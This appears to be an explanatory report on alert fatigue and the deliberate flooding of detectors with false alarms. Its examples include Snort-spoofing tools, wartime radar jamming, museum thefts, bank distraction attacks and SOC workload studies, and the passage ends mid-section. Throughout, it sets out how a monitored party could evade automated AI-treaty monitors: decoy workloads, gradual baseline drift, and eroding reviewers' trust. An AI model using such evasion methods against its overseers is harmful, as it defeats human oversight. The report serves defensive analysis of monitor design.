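# Alert fatigue and the deliberate flooding of automated detection systems with false alarms

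## What alert fatigue and noise flooding are

Alert fatigue is the tendency of people to respond to alerts more slowly, less carefully or not at all after many false or useless ones. It can arise wherever people have to check what a machine flags, as in control rooms, hospital wards and computer networks. In noise flooding, somebody exploits this weakness by deliberately causing many false alarms to hide real activity, exhaust the reviewers or discredit the detector. An alert, or alarm, is an automated detector's notice of a possible violation or attack. It is a false alarm, or false positive, if neither took place.

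Much of the research on alert fatigue and noise flooding comes from computer security. A security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's computer systems and investigates security alerts, may receive far more alerts than it can read. The automated monitors of an arms-control or AI agreement could create the same problem, with the complication that the monitored party controls much of what the sensors pick up. No AI treaty with such monitors is in force, so the evidence on AI comes from laboratory tests, simulations and design proposals.

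### From sensor to decision

Suppose somebody enters a wrong password for a company's database at two in the morning. The database's log, which is the sensor in this case, records the attempt. An intrusion detection system (IDS), software that inspects network traffic or computer activity and raises alerts on suspected attacks, gives the record a score. Stefan Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, distinguished two ways of scoring. Signature detection compares the record with known patterns of attack, while anomaly detection compares it with what is usual for that person or machine. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the IDS raises an alert. Otherwise the record stays in the log, and probably nobody reads it.

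The alert now enters a queue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, a survey of 119 works by Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), separates the upstream work of producing alerts from the downstream work of handling them at this point. Downstream software may remove alerts that look harmless, rank the rest and group those that seem related to the same incident. Triage means sorting alerts to decide which ones people investigate, in what order and how deeply. A tier-1 analyst then opens the alert, looks for an innocent explanation, such as an employee travelling, and either dismisses it or passes it to a tier-2 analyst for a longer investigation. The process ends with a decision to lock the account, respond to an attack or close the case. *RADAMS* (Huang and Zhu, 2021) describes a version of this process for industrial plants in which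 the tier-2 findings also help improve the rules that generate and sort alerts.

A detector's detection rate is the share of real violations or attacks that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless observations that it flags. Lowering the threshold for an alert raises both rates. Axelsson (1999) pointed out in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that both are 100% if the threshold is so low that everything triggers an alert, and zero if it is so high that nothing does. Engineers plot one rate against the other in a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and choosing a threshold means choosing a point on that curve.

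The base rate is the share of all observations that are real violations or attacks. It depends on the environment being monitored, so adjusting the detector's threshold does not change it.

### Precision and the base rate

An analyst who opens an alert wants to know how likely it is to be true. The answer is the precision, the share of alerts that are true, and it follows from the other three quantities by Bayes' theorem:

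precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]

The first product is the share of all observations that are harmful and trigger an alert, and the second is the share that are harmless but trigger one. When harmful observations are very rare, the second product can be much larger than the first even if the false-alarm rate looks tiny. People tend to overlook this, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

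Axelsson introduced the base-rate fallacy with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both ill and healthy people, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Among a million people, 100 are ill, and the test finds 99 of them. It also comes back positive for 9,999 of the 999,900 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 1% chance of being ill.

His computer example is a small site with a few dozen users that writes a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records are harmful. The figure of ten records came from an earlier study of intrusions, and the figure of two attempts a day was an informed guess. Treating each group of ten records as one event gives 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions.

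| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | Precision if the detector catches every intrusion | Precision if it catches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 67% | 58% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 17% | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2% | 1.4% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.14% |

Axelsson gave the figures for a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 and, with perfect detection, for one in 1,000, and recalculation confirms them. (The 1999 version misprints the best case as "0.66%" instead of 66%.) The detection rate affects precision much less than the false-alarm rate does here. At a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, raising the detection rate from 70% to 100% lifts precision from 58% to 67%. With perfect detection, raising the false-alarm rate to one in 1,000 cuts precision from 67% to 2%, so 98% of alerts are false even though the detector is wrong about only one harmless event in a thousand.

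The same arithmetic makes overall accuracy a nearly worthless measure, because a detector that never raised an alert at this site would classify 99.998% of events correctly.

Axelsson expected the situation to get worse, because faster computers write more records and the number of intrusions was unlikely to keep pace. Two decades later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found the fallacy still in effect and complained that the field had no clear idea of what a low false-alarm rate is. Ndichu and colleagues report that only about 0.01% of daily alerts at one large SOC were related to true attacks. That precision is about 200 times lower than the 2% in Axelsson's example, though other organisations may do better.

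Published false-alarm rates use different denominators, so readers need to check which one is meant. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) defines the rate as the probability that a non-intrusion triggers an alert, and this report does the same. Ndichu and colleagues define their false-positive rate as the share of harmless alerts that an analyst wrongly labels malicious. Axelsson wrote loosely of "a 50% false alarm rate" when he meant that half of all alerts are false. Under the survey's definition, that rate would have produced 50,000 false alarms a day at his small site. The number of false alarms also depends on the unit of observation. A detector that scores sensor data, such as power readings, in five-minute windows makes 288 judgements a day for every sensor, and each could produce a false alarm.

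### Accidental noise and deliberate flooding

Ordinary noise consists of false alarms that nobody causes on purpose. An employee may trigger one by forgetting a password. A monthly maintenance job that moves large files may look like theft if it didn't run while an anomaly detector was learning what is normal. There can be many such alarms, but their causes don't change in response to the detector, so next month's noise will probably resemble last month's. Operators can measure the noise over a few months, trace the worst sources and adjust the rules.

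An attacker can exploit false alarms without causing them. Axelsson repeats old security lore, which he traces to a 1948 source, that the time to get past an ordinary electronic alarm is during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms and likely to dismiss another. Huang and Zhu call such attacks reactive because they exploit an existing pattern of attention. They call attacks that change the pattern proactive, or informational denial-of-service attacks, and define them as sequences of feints and real attacks against various targets, with the feints meant to trigger alerts. In their example, an attacker repeatedly tries to log in to a database with wrong credentials while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. The failed logins fill the operators' screens, so the operators give the temperature sensor's alert too little attention, too late. A feint is also easier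 to prepare than a real attack, because it only has to trigger an alert.

*Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), a manual from the US standards institute NIST, uses the term "blinding" for traffic that sets off many alerts in a short time while the real attack runs separately. Early tools such as Stick and Snot generated this traffic automatically.

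In the formula, a flood lets the adversary choose the false-alarm rate, which otherwise depends on the detector and its surroundings. In the best case, Axelsson's site gets two true alerts and one false alarm a day. If an attacker produces 99 more harmless events that cross the threshold, the total rises to 102 alerts and precision drops from two-thirds to 2%. The detection rate doesn't change, and the volume of activity barely does, since 99 events are about a tenth of one percent of the day's total. A false-alarm rate measured on ordinary data is therefore a poor guide to how a detector will perform against someone who wants it to fail.

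Deliberate flooding is harder to deal with under a treaty than on a company network. Someone who sends thousands of bogus attacks at a company has no legitimate reason to do so, and the flood is itself evidence of hostility. Under a treaty, the operator, the party that runs the monitored facility, might cause false alarms by doing things the treaty allows. For instance, it could run a decoy workload, a permitted computation that produces the same signals as a prohibited one. The verifier, the party that checks compliance, would see a run of alerts, each with a lawful explanation.

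### What a flood can exhaust

A flood of false alarms can overload the sensor and its storage, fill the review queue, or wear down the reviewers' attention and trust. Each of these causes different damage and needs a different remedy.

A sensor under heavy load may be unable to analyse everything it receives. Scarfone and Mell note that network sensors can drop packets, the units in which data travel, and so miss incidents, and that attackers can generate traffic meant to exhaust or crash the sensor. In detectors that use machine learning, the processor is another weak point. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, catalogues attack techniques against AI systems, and its entry *Denial of AI Service* covers floods of requests, including inputs designed to require a lot of useless computation. If an overloaded sensor fails to record data, nobody can review that data later, however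 many reviewers there are.

Analysts fall behind when alerts arrive faster than they can close them. If the analysts at Axelsson's site can investigate 51 alerts a day, a flood that brings the total to 102 leaves 51 untouched each day. If they pick alerts at random, they will open only half of the true ones on average, so half of the intrusions will be missed that day even though the detector flagged them all. Ndichu and colleagues measure this problem with an uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. Ordinary noise already takes up much of analysts' time. Huang and Zhu cite an industry survey in which organisations spent nearly 21,000 hours a year on false alarms, roughly the working hours of ten full-time employees. MITRE's catalogue entry *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* describes deliberate flooding, in which an adversary submits junk inputs to increase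 the number of detections and waste analysts' time. The entry also covers AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, which an adversary might burden with minor actions that each require human approval. The entry defines a technique and is not evidence of how often anyone uses it.

Operators can stop paying attention to alarms and trusting them even when they have time to check them all. Axelsson thought that a security officer whose alarms were mostly false would soon learn to ignore all of them, even if there were few enough to investigate. He knew of no experiments on this in computer security and relied on research from power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested to him that most operators lose faith in an alarm by the time half its alerts are false. Later studies have examined security analysts more directly. *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience*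 (2021) compares feints to the superfluous requests in an ordinary denial-of-service attack, except that feints use up operators' attention and reasoning rather than a computer's resources. Huang and Zhu's results come from simulated operators, so they show how such an attack could work but not how strongly it would affect real staff.

Extra analysts can clear a backlog of alerts, but they do little to restore users' trust in a detector. The reviewers' loss of confidence may also spread to the institution that pays for the system. MITRE's entry *Erode AI Model Integrity* describes an adversary who degrades a model's performance over time until the victim spends money on repairs and goes back to doing the work by hand. That might be enough for a party that wants to get rid of a monitor, even if the attack hides no particular violation.

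### Treaty monitors that exist and those that do not

A machine-learning treaty monitor is software that sorts seismic, satellite, camera or power data and passes suspicious items to people. It follows the same steps as a SOC. Sensors record data, a program scores it, and items above a threshold go to analysts, who decide which need an explanation. Unlike in a SOC, governments then have to judge whether an unexplained item breaches the treaty and what to do about it.

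At least one such system is in use. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has not entered into force, but its preparatory organisation, the CTBTO, already runs the monitoring network. According to a statement on the treaty by CTBTO (2025), stations send their data over a secure global network to an International Data Centre, which processes and analyses them and makes both the data and its own products available to states. *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA*, a poster by Ali, Qorbani and colleagues at the centre, describes how automatic processing turns signals from seismic, underwater and infrasound stations into lists of events. Analysts review a list, check further candidates found by scanning programs, and issue a reviewed bulletin. NET-VISA, a machine-learning program based on Bayesian inference, has been one of those scanners since January 2018.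 It adds candidates, but the analysts still decide what goes into the bulletin.

Verification of AI agreements has only reached the stage of proposals and early tests. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper published by RAND before peer review, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) proposed six layers of verification for computing that uses thousands of AI chips. One relies on security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices: network taps that intercept data passing between chips, and analog sensors that record physical quantities such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. Baker and colleagues write that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested, and that the chip and device layers will probably remain open to circumvention until research progresses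 substantially. Researchers have tested power-based detectors of AI training in the laboratory, but no treaty body has run one, so their false-alarm rate in service is unknown.

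## How attackers have flooded detection systems with false alerts

### False alerts on demand

Some of the best-documented floods targeted Snort, a free network IDS that works by signature detection. Each of its rules describes the packets of one known attack by their protocol, the addresses they travel between and often a string of characters in their contents. Snort raises an alert when a packet fits a rule, even if the packet is harmless. Anybody can download the rules, since defenders need to read, share and correct them, but this lets attackers learn exactly what sets off an alert. Early versions of Snort also judged each packet by itself, without checking whether it belonged to a real exchange between two computers.

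In 2001, Patton, Yurcik and Doss, in *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS*, named the deliberate triggering of false alerts "squealing", after the pig in Snort's logo. They used a program they had written for testing routers and firewalls to send Snort 1.6.3 packets that imitated the attacks in its rules. The program could imitate nearly all of them and trigger several hundred different alerts, one after another or all at once. They did not release it, and they reported the weakness to the American authorities. The experiment showed that an outsider could trigger almost any of Snort's alerts at will. It included no analysts and no real attack hidden among the false alerts, so it did not test how a flood would affect the people reading them. They tested only Snort, but thought it highly likely that other products, including anomaly detectors, were vulnerable too.

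They listed several uses for forged alerts. An attacker could hide a real intrusion among them, which is the only one of these uses that depends on sheer volume. He could fake the source address so that an innocent party seemed to be attacking. He could also discredit the whole record as evidence, because anyone accused on the strength of it could point to the planted alerts. Another use, which they called target conditioning, was to repeat some activity until the administrator had investigated it and marked it as a false alarm, and then use the same activity for a real attack. The attacker could also feed misleading data to an anomaly detector, especially while it was learning what is normal.

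The flooding tools that made the news relied on volume. Tedesco and Aickelin (2008), in *Data Reduction in Intrusion Alert Correlation*, recall the "media furore" of March 2001, when the FBI warned about Stick, an unreleased flooding tool that supposedly disarmed intrusion detection systems. According to Patton and colleagues, Stick could imitate 450 attacks from random addresses within two seconds. Stick and another tool, Snot, built their fake attacks directly from Snort's rules, and the random addresses made it hard for a firewall to block the flood. Tedesco and Aickelin see the target as the channel between the detector and the person watching it. Designers had some reason to give that channel limited capacity, because they build for the common case and alerts are supposed to be rare.

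Two years later, in *An Experience Developing an IDS Stimulator*, Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer used the same technique to test detectors, which also measured how well it worked. They first tried Snot against Snort 1.8.6, a slightly newer version than Snot was written for. It triggered the right alert for 528 of 1,212 rules, or 44%. Their own tool, Mucus, triggered the right alert for 949 of 1,243 rules, or 76%, and did so reliably in 100 runs with randomly varied packets. None of the packets could have harmed a computer. Mucus sent only ten packets a second on an isolated network, so the test measured whether alerts could be forged, not whether they would overwhelm anyone.

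Mutz and colleagues then sent the same packets to Net Prowler, a commercial IDS whose maker would not disclose its rules. It raised about 101 alerts per run, roughly one for every nine forged attacks. This could have meant either that Net Prowler resisted flooding or that it wasn't looking for most of these attacks. To find out, they ran seven real attacks and a forged version of each. Snort raised an alert every time. Net Prowler missed both versions of five attacks and raised alerts for both versions of another. In only one case did it do what a good detector should, which is to catch the real attack and ignore the imitation. Seven attacks are a small sample, but tests of a monitor's resistance to false alarms should also include real violations, because a monitor that detects nothing would raise no false alarms. Keeping its rules secret gave Net Prowler only limited protection. Packets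 based on another product's public rules still triggered some of them, presumably because both products look for some of the same attacks.

### Checking whether a connection is real

TCP, the protocol that carries most web and email traffic, begins every connection with a handshake of three messages between the two computers. The simplest forged TCP packets arrived without this handshake, which made them easy to recognize. Patton and colleagues had proposed that detectors check for it, and from version 1.8 Snort could track connections and ignore TCP packets that belonged to none. Tedesco and Aickelin point out that an attacker then has to send at least three packets instead of one and find a computer inside the network that will answer, which a firewall may prevent.

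Mutz and colleagues ran their test with tracking switched off, which was the default in the version they used, and again with it on.

| Protocol | Snort rules triggered without tracking | With tracking |
|---|---|---|
| TCP | 739 | 0 |
| UDP | 130 | 130 |
| ICMP | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 949 | 210 |

Tracking removed 78% of the forgeable alerts. It made no difference for UDP, which carries traffic such as address look-ups, or ICMP, which carries network error messages and tests, because neither has a handshake to check. The table counts kinds of alert, and an attacker can trigger any remaining kind repeatedly, so tracking reduced the variety of a possible flood more than its size.

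As another defence, Patton and colleagues had suggested randomly changing how the detector matches packets while it runs, so that attackers who know the rules can't be sure of triggering an alert. But they noted that some attacks can be recognised in only one way, and that attackers would learn to adapt, making their forgeries harder to spot.

Snort's maintainers also argued that flooding is self-defeating. In the project's FAQ, quoted by the mailing-list user cc (2003) in *STEALTH ACTIVITY (unknown) detection*, they said that connection tracking could defeat tools like Stick and Snot, and that even without it Snort would get through an alert storm without losing many alerts. They added that a huge number of alerts would warn a good analyst that somebody was trying to get past. Patton and colleagues had similarly expected competent administrators to recognise Stick.

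Considering only established connections works well against a crude flood of forged TCP packets, but not against several other kinds of flood. A user who had left Snot running overnight complained that Snort had stopped because the computer could create no more files, and that he still got most of the alerts after telling Snort to do this. In *Snot attacks and -z est option*, Green (2002), one of Snort's developers, replied on the mailing list that he suspected a badly configured log, and asked whether the remaining alerts came from UDP and ICMP. He added that a crowd of hijacked computers sending real queries could set off just as many alerts, "and they would be valid". Checking for forgery does not stop such a flood because the queries are real, and the same would be true of a decoy workload under an AI agreement.

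Tedesco and Aickelin note that some genuine attacks also consist of a single packet, so the rules for detecting them have to ignore the state of the connection. An analyst who realises that a flood is under way still has to find the real attack in it. Capping the number of alerts per second makes the flood smaller but may discard the alert for the real attack. To reduce that risk, Tedesco and Aickelin's program arranges known attacks in a graph, in which one step makes the next possible, and caps the alerts for each step separately, so that a flood of one kind doesn't crowd out the others. It also reports how many alerts it holds back. But it treats all the alerts it holds back at one step as identical, which Tedesco and Aickelin admit is unrealistic, so an attacker could still hide a real attack among forgeries of the same kind.

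### Bursts, slow rises and convincing decoys

The maintainers' argument also assumes that a flood looks like a flood. Attackers have other options, and the three patterns below exploit different weaknesses.

| Pattern | False alarms needed | What it exploits | What may give it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden burst | Hundreds or thousands in a short time | Limited storage and limited staff | The burst itself |
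| Slow rise | A little more each day or week | The habit of comparing today with yesterday | Comparison with records from before the rise began |
| A few convincing decoys | Sometimes two or three | The belief that the alarm is faulty | An independent check of what caused each alarm |

Burglars were causing sudden bursts of alarm failures long before anyone wrote Stick, a tool that floods intrusion detection systems with false alerts. In the "Locks and Alarms" chapter of *Security Engineering*, Anderson (2020) describes thieves in New Jersey who cut three main telephone cables, knocking out the phones and alarm equipment of three police stations and thousands of homes and businesses. They then stole watches worth $2.1 million wholesale. In Oklahoma, a deputy sheriff cut the lines to 50,000 homes in Tulsa before burgling a narcotics warehouse. In London, somebody blew up a telephone exchange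 that served dozens of shops in the jewellery quarter. Anderson calls these attacks the burglar's equivalent of a nuclear strike. They are obvious at once but still work, because cutting the line silences the alarm at the target and the police can't visit every other affected building in time. So even if a burst warns a good analyst, the warning helps only if somebody is free to act on it.

In February 1942 the German battlecruisers *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* and the heavy cruiser *Prinz Eugen* sailed from Brest, in western France, through the English Channel to Germany, in an operation that became known as the Channel Dash. The Germans had to jam the British coastal radar to get past it, but a sudden increase in jamming would have warned the British. According to Byford's *'Executive Fuller!'*, a study in the Royal Air Force's journal, General Martini, the Luftwaffe's director of communications,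 therefore gradually made the jamming longer and stronger over two weeks so that the radar operators would get used to it. British watch officers who thought the noise suspicious were called "scaremongers". The ships went undetected for fourteen hours after leaving harbour.

Accounts of the build-up differ. The Canadian War Museum's *Canadian History of RADAR* puts it at three days instead of two weeks. The RAF's *Squadron Leader Bill Igoe and the 1942 Channel Dash* (2022) describes low-power jamming that began in early February and grew slowly to disguise its source. But according to German naval papers from the week before the operation, the navy believed that the British recognised jamming as soon as it began, and wanted it to start abruptly on the day, once the ships were well on their way. The gradual build-up is the usual account, but its details and its contribution to the German success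 are uncertain. The RAF's account also cites bad weather, equipment failures on the patrol aircraft and poor planning. Byford adds that excessive secrecy kept many of the airmen from knowing what they were looking for.

Jamming buries the signal in noise, whereas false alarms are separate alerts that somebody has to check, but both affect what operators consider normal. A new type of radar near Dover had tracked something moving north-east at 25 knots, and the first people to see the plots took them for air-sea rescue aircraft. Squadron Leader Bill Igoe, who came on duty later that morning, avoided this mistake by considering the speed. He reasoned that 25 knots was too fast for a convoy of freighters and far too slow for aircraft, but about right for battleships. He telephoned a warning and sent two Spitfires to look. According to the RAF's account, his warning did not get the priority it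 deserved. At least one sensor had therefore worked, and the delay came from how people interpreted and passed on its readings.

Software that keeps updating its baseline for normal activity can make the same mistake as the operators. Suppose an anomaly detector flags any month in which activity is more than 20% above the month before. If activity grows by 10% a month, the detector never raises an alert, even though activity more than triples in a year. Patton and colleagues warned of attackers who feed an anomaly detector this sort of misleading data, though they did not test it. A detector with a fixed baseline would catch the growth, but it would also raise false alarms whenever activity grew for innocent reasons.

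An attacker may need only a few convincing false alarms to make guards ignore a real one. Anderson illustrates this with an invented art thief called Bruno. On a stormy night, Bruno sets off a gallery's perimeter alarm, leaves no sign that anyone was there, and hides in the bushes. The guards come out and find nothing. When he sets it off again half an hour later, they don't respond, and he goes in. The storm provides an innocent explanation for the first alarm. The location also helps him because, according to Anderson, false alarms are hardest to prevent at the outer perimeter, which is also where guards most need a reliable alarm if they are to arrive in time.

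Police rules can make the trick easier. Anderson reports that after a site has had typically three to five false alarms in a year, many police forces stop sending a car until the alarm company or a keyholder has checked the site. This makes sense for police with too few cars, but a burglar who knows the rule also knows how many false alarms he needs. Alarm companies often look at the site by video before they call the police, and many forces give priority to alarms confirmed this way. Anderson doesn't think this solves the problem, since an intruder can put out the lights, start a fire or set off alarms in neighbouring buildings.

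Thieves used repeated false alarms to burgle the National Art Gallery in Athens in January 2012. Officials said that somebody had set off the alarms many times on the Sunday, until the guards disabled at least one of them (Boettcher, 2012, *Picasso Works Stolen From Greece's Largest Art Museum*, ABC News). The thieves came in through a balcony door early on Monday and left with three works, including a Picasso. A strike had left the gallery short of guards. The newspaper Dawn later described an official report on the theft, which found that the alarms already tended to ring for no reason because batteries were dead or missing, and that the burglar had repeatedly set one off by moving an unlocked door. The guards had no radios and no training for the job.

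Police arrested a 49-year-old man who, Daily Maverick reported, confessed to stealing the paintings and led officers to the forest where he had hidden them. The claim that he set off the alarms to mislead the guards is an inference from the order of events, though it seems a strong one. The faulty batteries helped him because they had already caused false alarms. The guards therefore had an explanation ready, and a few more false alarms were enough to make them switch one alarm off. A monitor that often gives false alerts in normal use is easy to discredit for the same reason.

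### Distraction as cover for fraud and intrusion

Criminals have also flooded banks and their customers, though more often with traffic or email than with false alerts. The aim is similarly to keep people busy while a crime takes place. It is usually easy to show that the flood and the crime happened close together, but much harder to show that the flood was meant to cover the crime.

In September 2012 the FBI and two partner organisations warned American banks about thieves who used stolen employee passwords to make wire transfers. In some cases a denial-of-service attack had hit the bank's website before or after the transfers. The organisations inferred from the timing that the attacks were probably a distraction to stop staff from noticing the fraud in time. The journalist Brian Krebs described one such case in *DDoS Attack on Bank Hid $900,000 Cyberheist* (2013). On Christmas Eve 2012,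 thieves took more than $900,000 from the account of a Californian construction company while its bank was dealing with an attack on its website. The timing makes a distraction plausible, but ruling out a coincidence or a second group of attackers would take a confession or messages between the thieves.

Mass email can work in a similar way against a single person. A fraudster with access to someone's shopping account may sign up the owner's address for thousands of newsletters so that the owner misses the confirmation of a purchase. In 2024 Microsoft described a criminal group that used the flood as a pretext instead. The group sent employees large amounts of junk mail, then phoned them, posing as technical support and offering to fix the problem. Employees who accepted gave the caller remote control of their computers. In January 2025 the security company Sophos reported more than 15 similar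 incidents within three months, some involving as many as 3,000 messages in less than an hour and calls through Microsoft Teams.

The purpose is clear here because the caller refers to the flood and uses it. The attacker mainly wanted to create a problem and then offer help with it, and only secondarily, if at all, to hide something. The equivalent for a monitoring system would be a party that causes so many false alarms that the reviewers accept its offer to recalibrate the sensors or filter the alerts. None of the bank or email cases tests an automated monitor.

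It is also easy to mistake a coincidence for a deliberate distraction. Denial-of-service attacks and junk mail are common, so some will coincide with a fraud by chance, and investigators look for a flood more carefully after a theft than on an ordinary day. Huang and Zhu assume in their model of feints and real attacks that the attacker coordinates the two. The bank cases are consistent with such coordination but don't show how common it is.

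### Floods that hide nothing

False reports can also swamp reviewers when nobody means to distract them. curl, a free program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices, used to pay people who found security flaws in it. Once language models could write a plausible report in seconds, the project began to receive reports of flaws that did not exist. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of the reports in the first half of 2025 were machine-written rubbish, and that only about 5% of all reports described a real vulnerability.

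The volume was tiny by the standards of a SOC, at about two reports a week. But security reports need careful reading, and Stenberg estimated that each one took three or four members of a seven-person, mostly volunteer team between half an hour and three hours each. That is 3 to 24 working hours a week in total. Refuting a bad report may take longer than confirming a good one, because the reader has to rule out every way the claim might be true. The number of alerts needed to overwhelm a team therefore depends on how long each one takes to dismiss.

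Most of the people who sent these reports to curl presumably hoped for a reward or believed what the software had told them, and none had an attack to hide. The project could therefore respond by removing the incentive, and it stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. That response would make no sense against a saboteur. Someone who wanted to keep curl's developers from reading a genuine report could have sent the same material and given them just as much to read.

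## What heavy loads of false alarms do to analysts

In 2013 thieves broke into the network of the American retail chain Target and installed malware that stole customers' credit card data. Target had bought a $1.6 million malware detector a few months earlier. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) reports that the detector raised a high-risk alarm, which the company's SOC in Bangalore passed on to its SOC in Minneapolis, where nobody acted. The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that function off.

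Nothing suggests that the thieves had flooded Target with false alarms. Alahmadi and colleagues think the staff may have been sceptical of the alarm, and say that most SOCs avoid automatic responses because false alarms have made them distrust their tools. But Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019), in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*, write that the main SOC failed to act "for unknown reasons". Alert fatigue is therefore only a possible explanation for Target's failure to respond to a true alert.

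### Four reasons for missing a true alert

The term "alert fatigue" covers at least four different problems, which call for different remedies.

| Problem | What makes it worse | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time per alert | More alerts per analyst, whether true or false | More analysts or fewer alerts |
| Learned distrust of the alarm | A smaller share of true alerts, even if there are few alerts in total | A more precise detector, and time for people to notice the improvement |
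| Missing rare targets because they are rare | Fewer real cases among those reviewed, even with plenty of time | Mixing in known test cases |
| Loss of vigilance over a shift | More hours on the task | Breaks and shorter shifts |

Analysts who are short of time leave alerts unopened or close them after a glance, but their performance should recover as soon as the load drops. If they distrust the alarm, they may ignore it even on a quiet day. When real cases are rare, an analyst may examine the right alert properly and still not recognise the attack, because nearly all similar alerts have been harmless. Vigilance should decline from hour to hour and recover after a rest.

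A flood of false alarms can cause the first three problems at once, and may cause the fourth if people work longer hours to keep up. This makes it hard to tell from field studies which problem caused a missed alert.

### How much time analysts have

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues measured the alert load at the SOC of an American supercomputing centre, where nine people protect a network with more than 17,000 users. They collected 115.6 million alerts from one network monitoring tool over 1,329 days between 2018 and 2022. The alerts averaged about 135,000 a day up to August 2020 and about 25,000 a day from December 2020. By then, a router was automatically blocking some of the suspicious addresses, which dealt with 45% of the alerts and left about 13,800 a day for people.

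If all nine staff did nothing but read these alerts for eight hours a day, seven days a week, they would have about 19 seconds for each. Spending five minutes on each alert would require 143 people working each day. Analysts presumably skip whole categories of alert and look for what stands out. The true load was larger, because the count leaves out alerts from other tools, such as those that monitor individual computers.

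Yang and colleagues then sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the second period by cause.

| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attack | 0.01% |
| Failed attack | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

A benign trigger is an alert that correctly matches its rule but has a legitimate explanation, such as a report of weak encryption on a computer that the organisation is about to retire. The 0.01% may well be the source of the identical figure in Ndichu and colleagues' survey, so the two shouldn't count as independent findings. It is also a narrow measure of precision, since at least 27% of the alerts were true if failed attacks count as attacks. Some of the unknown alerts may also have come from attacks that the SOC never discovered.

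The 0.01% consists of 1,114 alerts, and a single break-in in November 2021 caused 1,101 of them. At 3:42 a.m., an attacker got into a server through a database account that had no password. The first alert came two minutes later, when the server began scanning other computers. The average computer on this network set off 0.14 alerts in four hours, so more than a thousand from one machine should have been easy to spot. An analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off at 7:11, about three and a half hours after the break-in. The same attacker had scanned the network on five days about a month earlier. Each scan had raised an alert, but these signals were too weak to attract attention.

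The delay fits a wider pattern at the SOC, which operates around the clock but has more people on duty during the day. Among the attacks for which Yang and colleagues knew the hour, more began outside working hours than during them, but the SOC discovered most of them during working hours, with a peak between eight and ten in the morning. The attackers may have started at those hours because they live in other time zones, but analysts still took longer to notice alerts at night. This suggests that a shortage of people delays detection, although Yang and colleagues did not test whether tiredness or distrust also played a part.

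### Whether analysts see false alarms as a problem

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 security practitioners and interviewed 21 people at seven SOCs (five in Britain, one in Bulgaria and one in India). In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming, and four did not.

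The "99%" in the paper's title comes from one interviewee, a lead analyst, who said, "We know 99% of the alarms we generate are false positives." This was his estimate for his own workplace, not a measured rate. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of these alarms were benign triggers. For example, one interviewee described a customer who sold an item called a "drop table", presumably a folding side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm. The SOC couldn't turn off this detection rule, which it needed to catch real attacks.

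Somebody still has to find the innocent explanation for a benign trigger, but the distinction affects the remedy. A more accurate sensor would not have helped with the drop table, because the words were in the data. The analyst needed to know what the customer sold. In another case, a team investigated a large amount of unfamiliar network traffic and found that it came from a new security tool. Nobody had told them about the tool, and the networking team at the next desks didn't know about it either.

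Kokulu and colleagues got a different answer in 45-minute interviews with 18 analysts and managers from six industries. Fifteen of the 18 said that false positives were not a major issue for their SOC. (The paper's introduction says that none of them saw a major issue, but its breakdown implies that one analyst and two managers did.) The most common complaint was that people could not see the whole network they were supposed to protect.

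These results conflict less than they seem to. The survey covered whether false alarms were frequent and whether alerts were overwhelming, while Kokulu and colleagues asked about major issues, and frequent false alarms need not be a major issue if analysts can dismiss them quickly. Some of Kokulu's interviewees may also not have counted benign triggers as false positives. The workplaces differed too. Five of the seven SOCs that Alahmadi and colleagues visited sold their services to other organisations, and analysts there described passing on doubtful alarms for fear of fines or of looking incompetent. Only five of Kokulu's 18 interviewees worked for such a provider.

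All of Kokulu's interviewees also said that they adjusted their rules by hand to reduce false positives, which may explain their relative calm. But one manager said that he could get rid of every false positive only by missing some real attacks, and a tired analyst may be tempted to suppress too much. Both studies relied on what people said about their work, which is good evidence of how the work feels but weak evidence of how many attacks analysts miss, because they can't report attacks they never noticed.

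### Whether people stop responding

Laboratory experiments can control how many alarms are true. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90% of their subjects matched their response rate to the expected share of true alarms. If a quarter of the alarms were likely to be true, they answered roughly a quarter of them. The rest answered either all the alarms or none.

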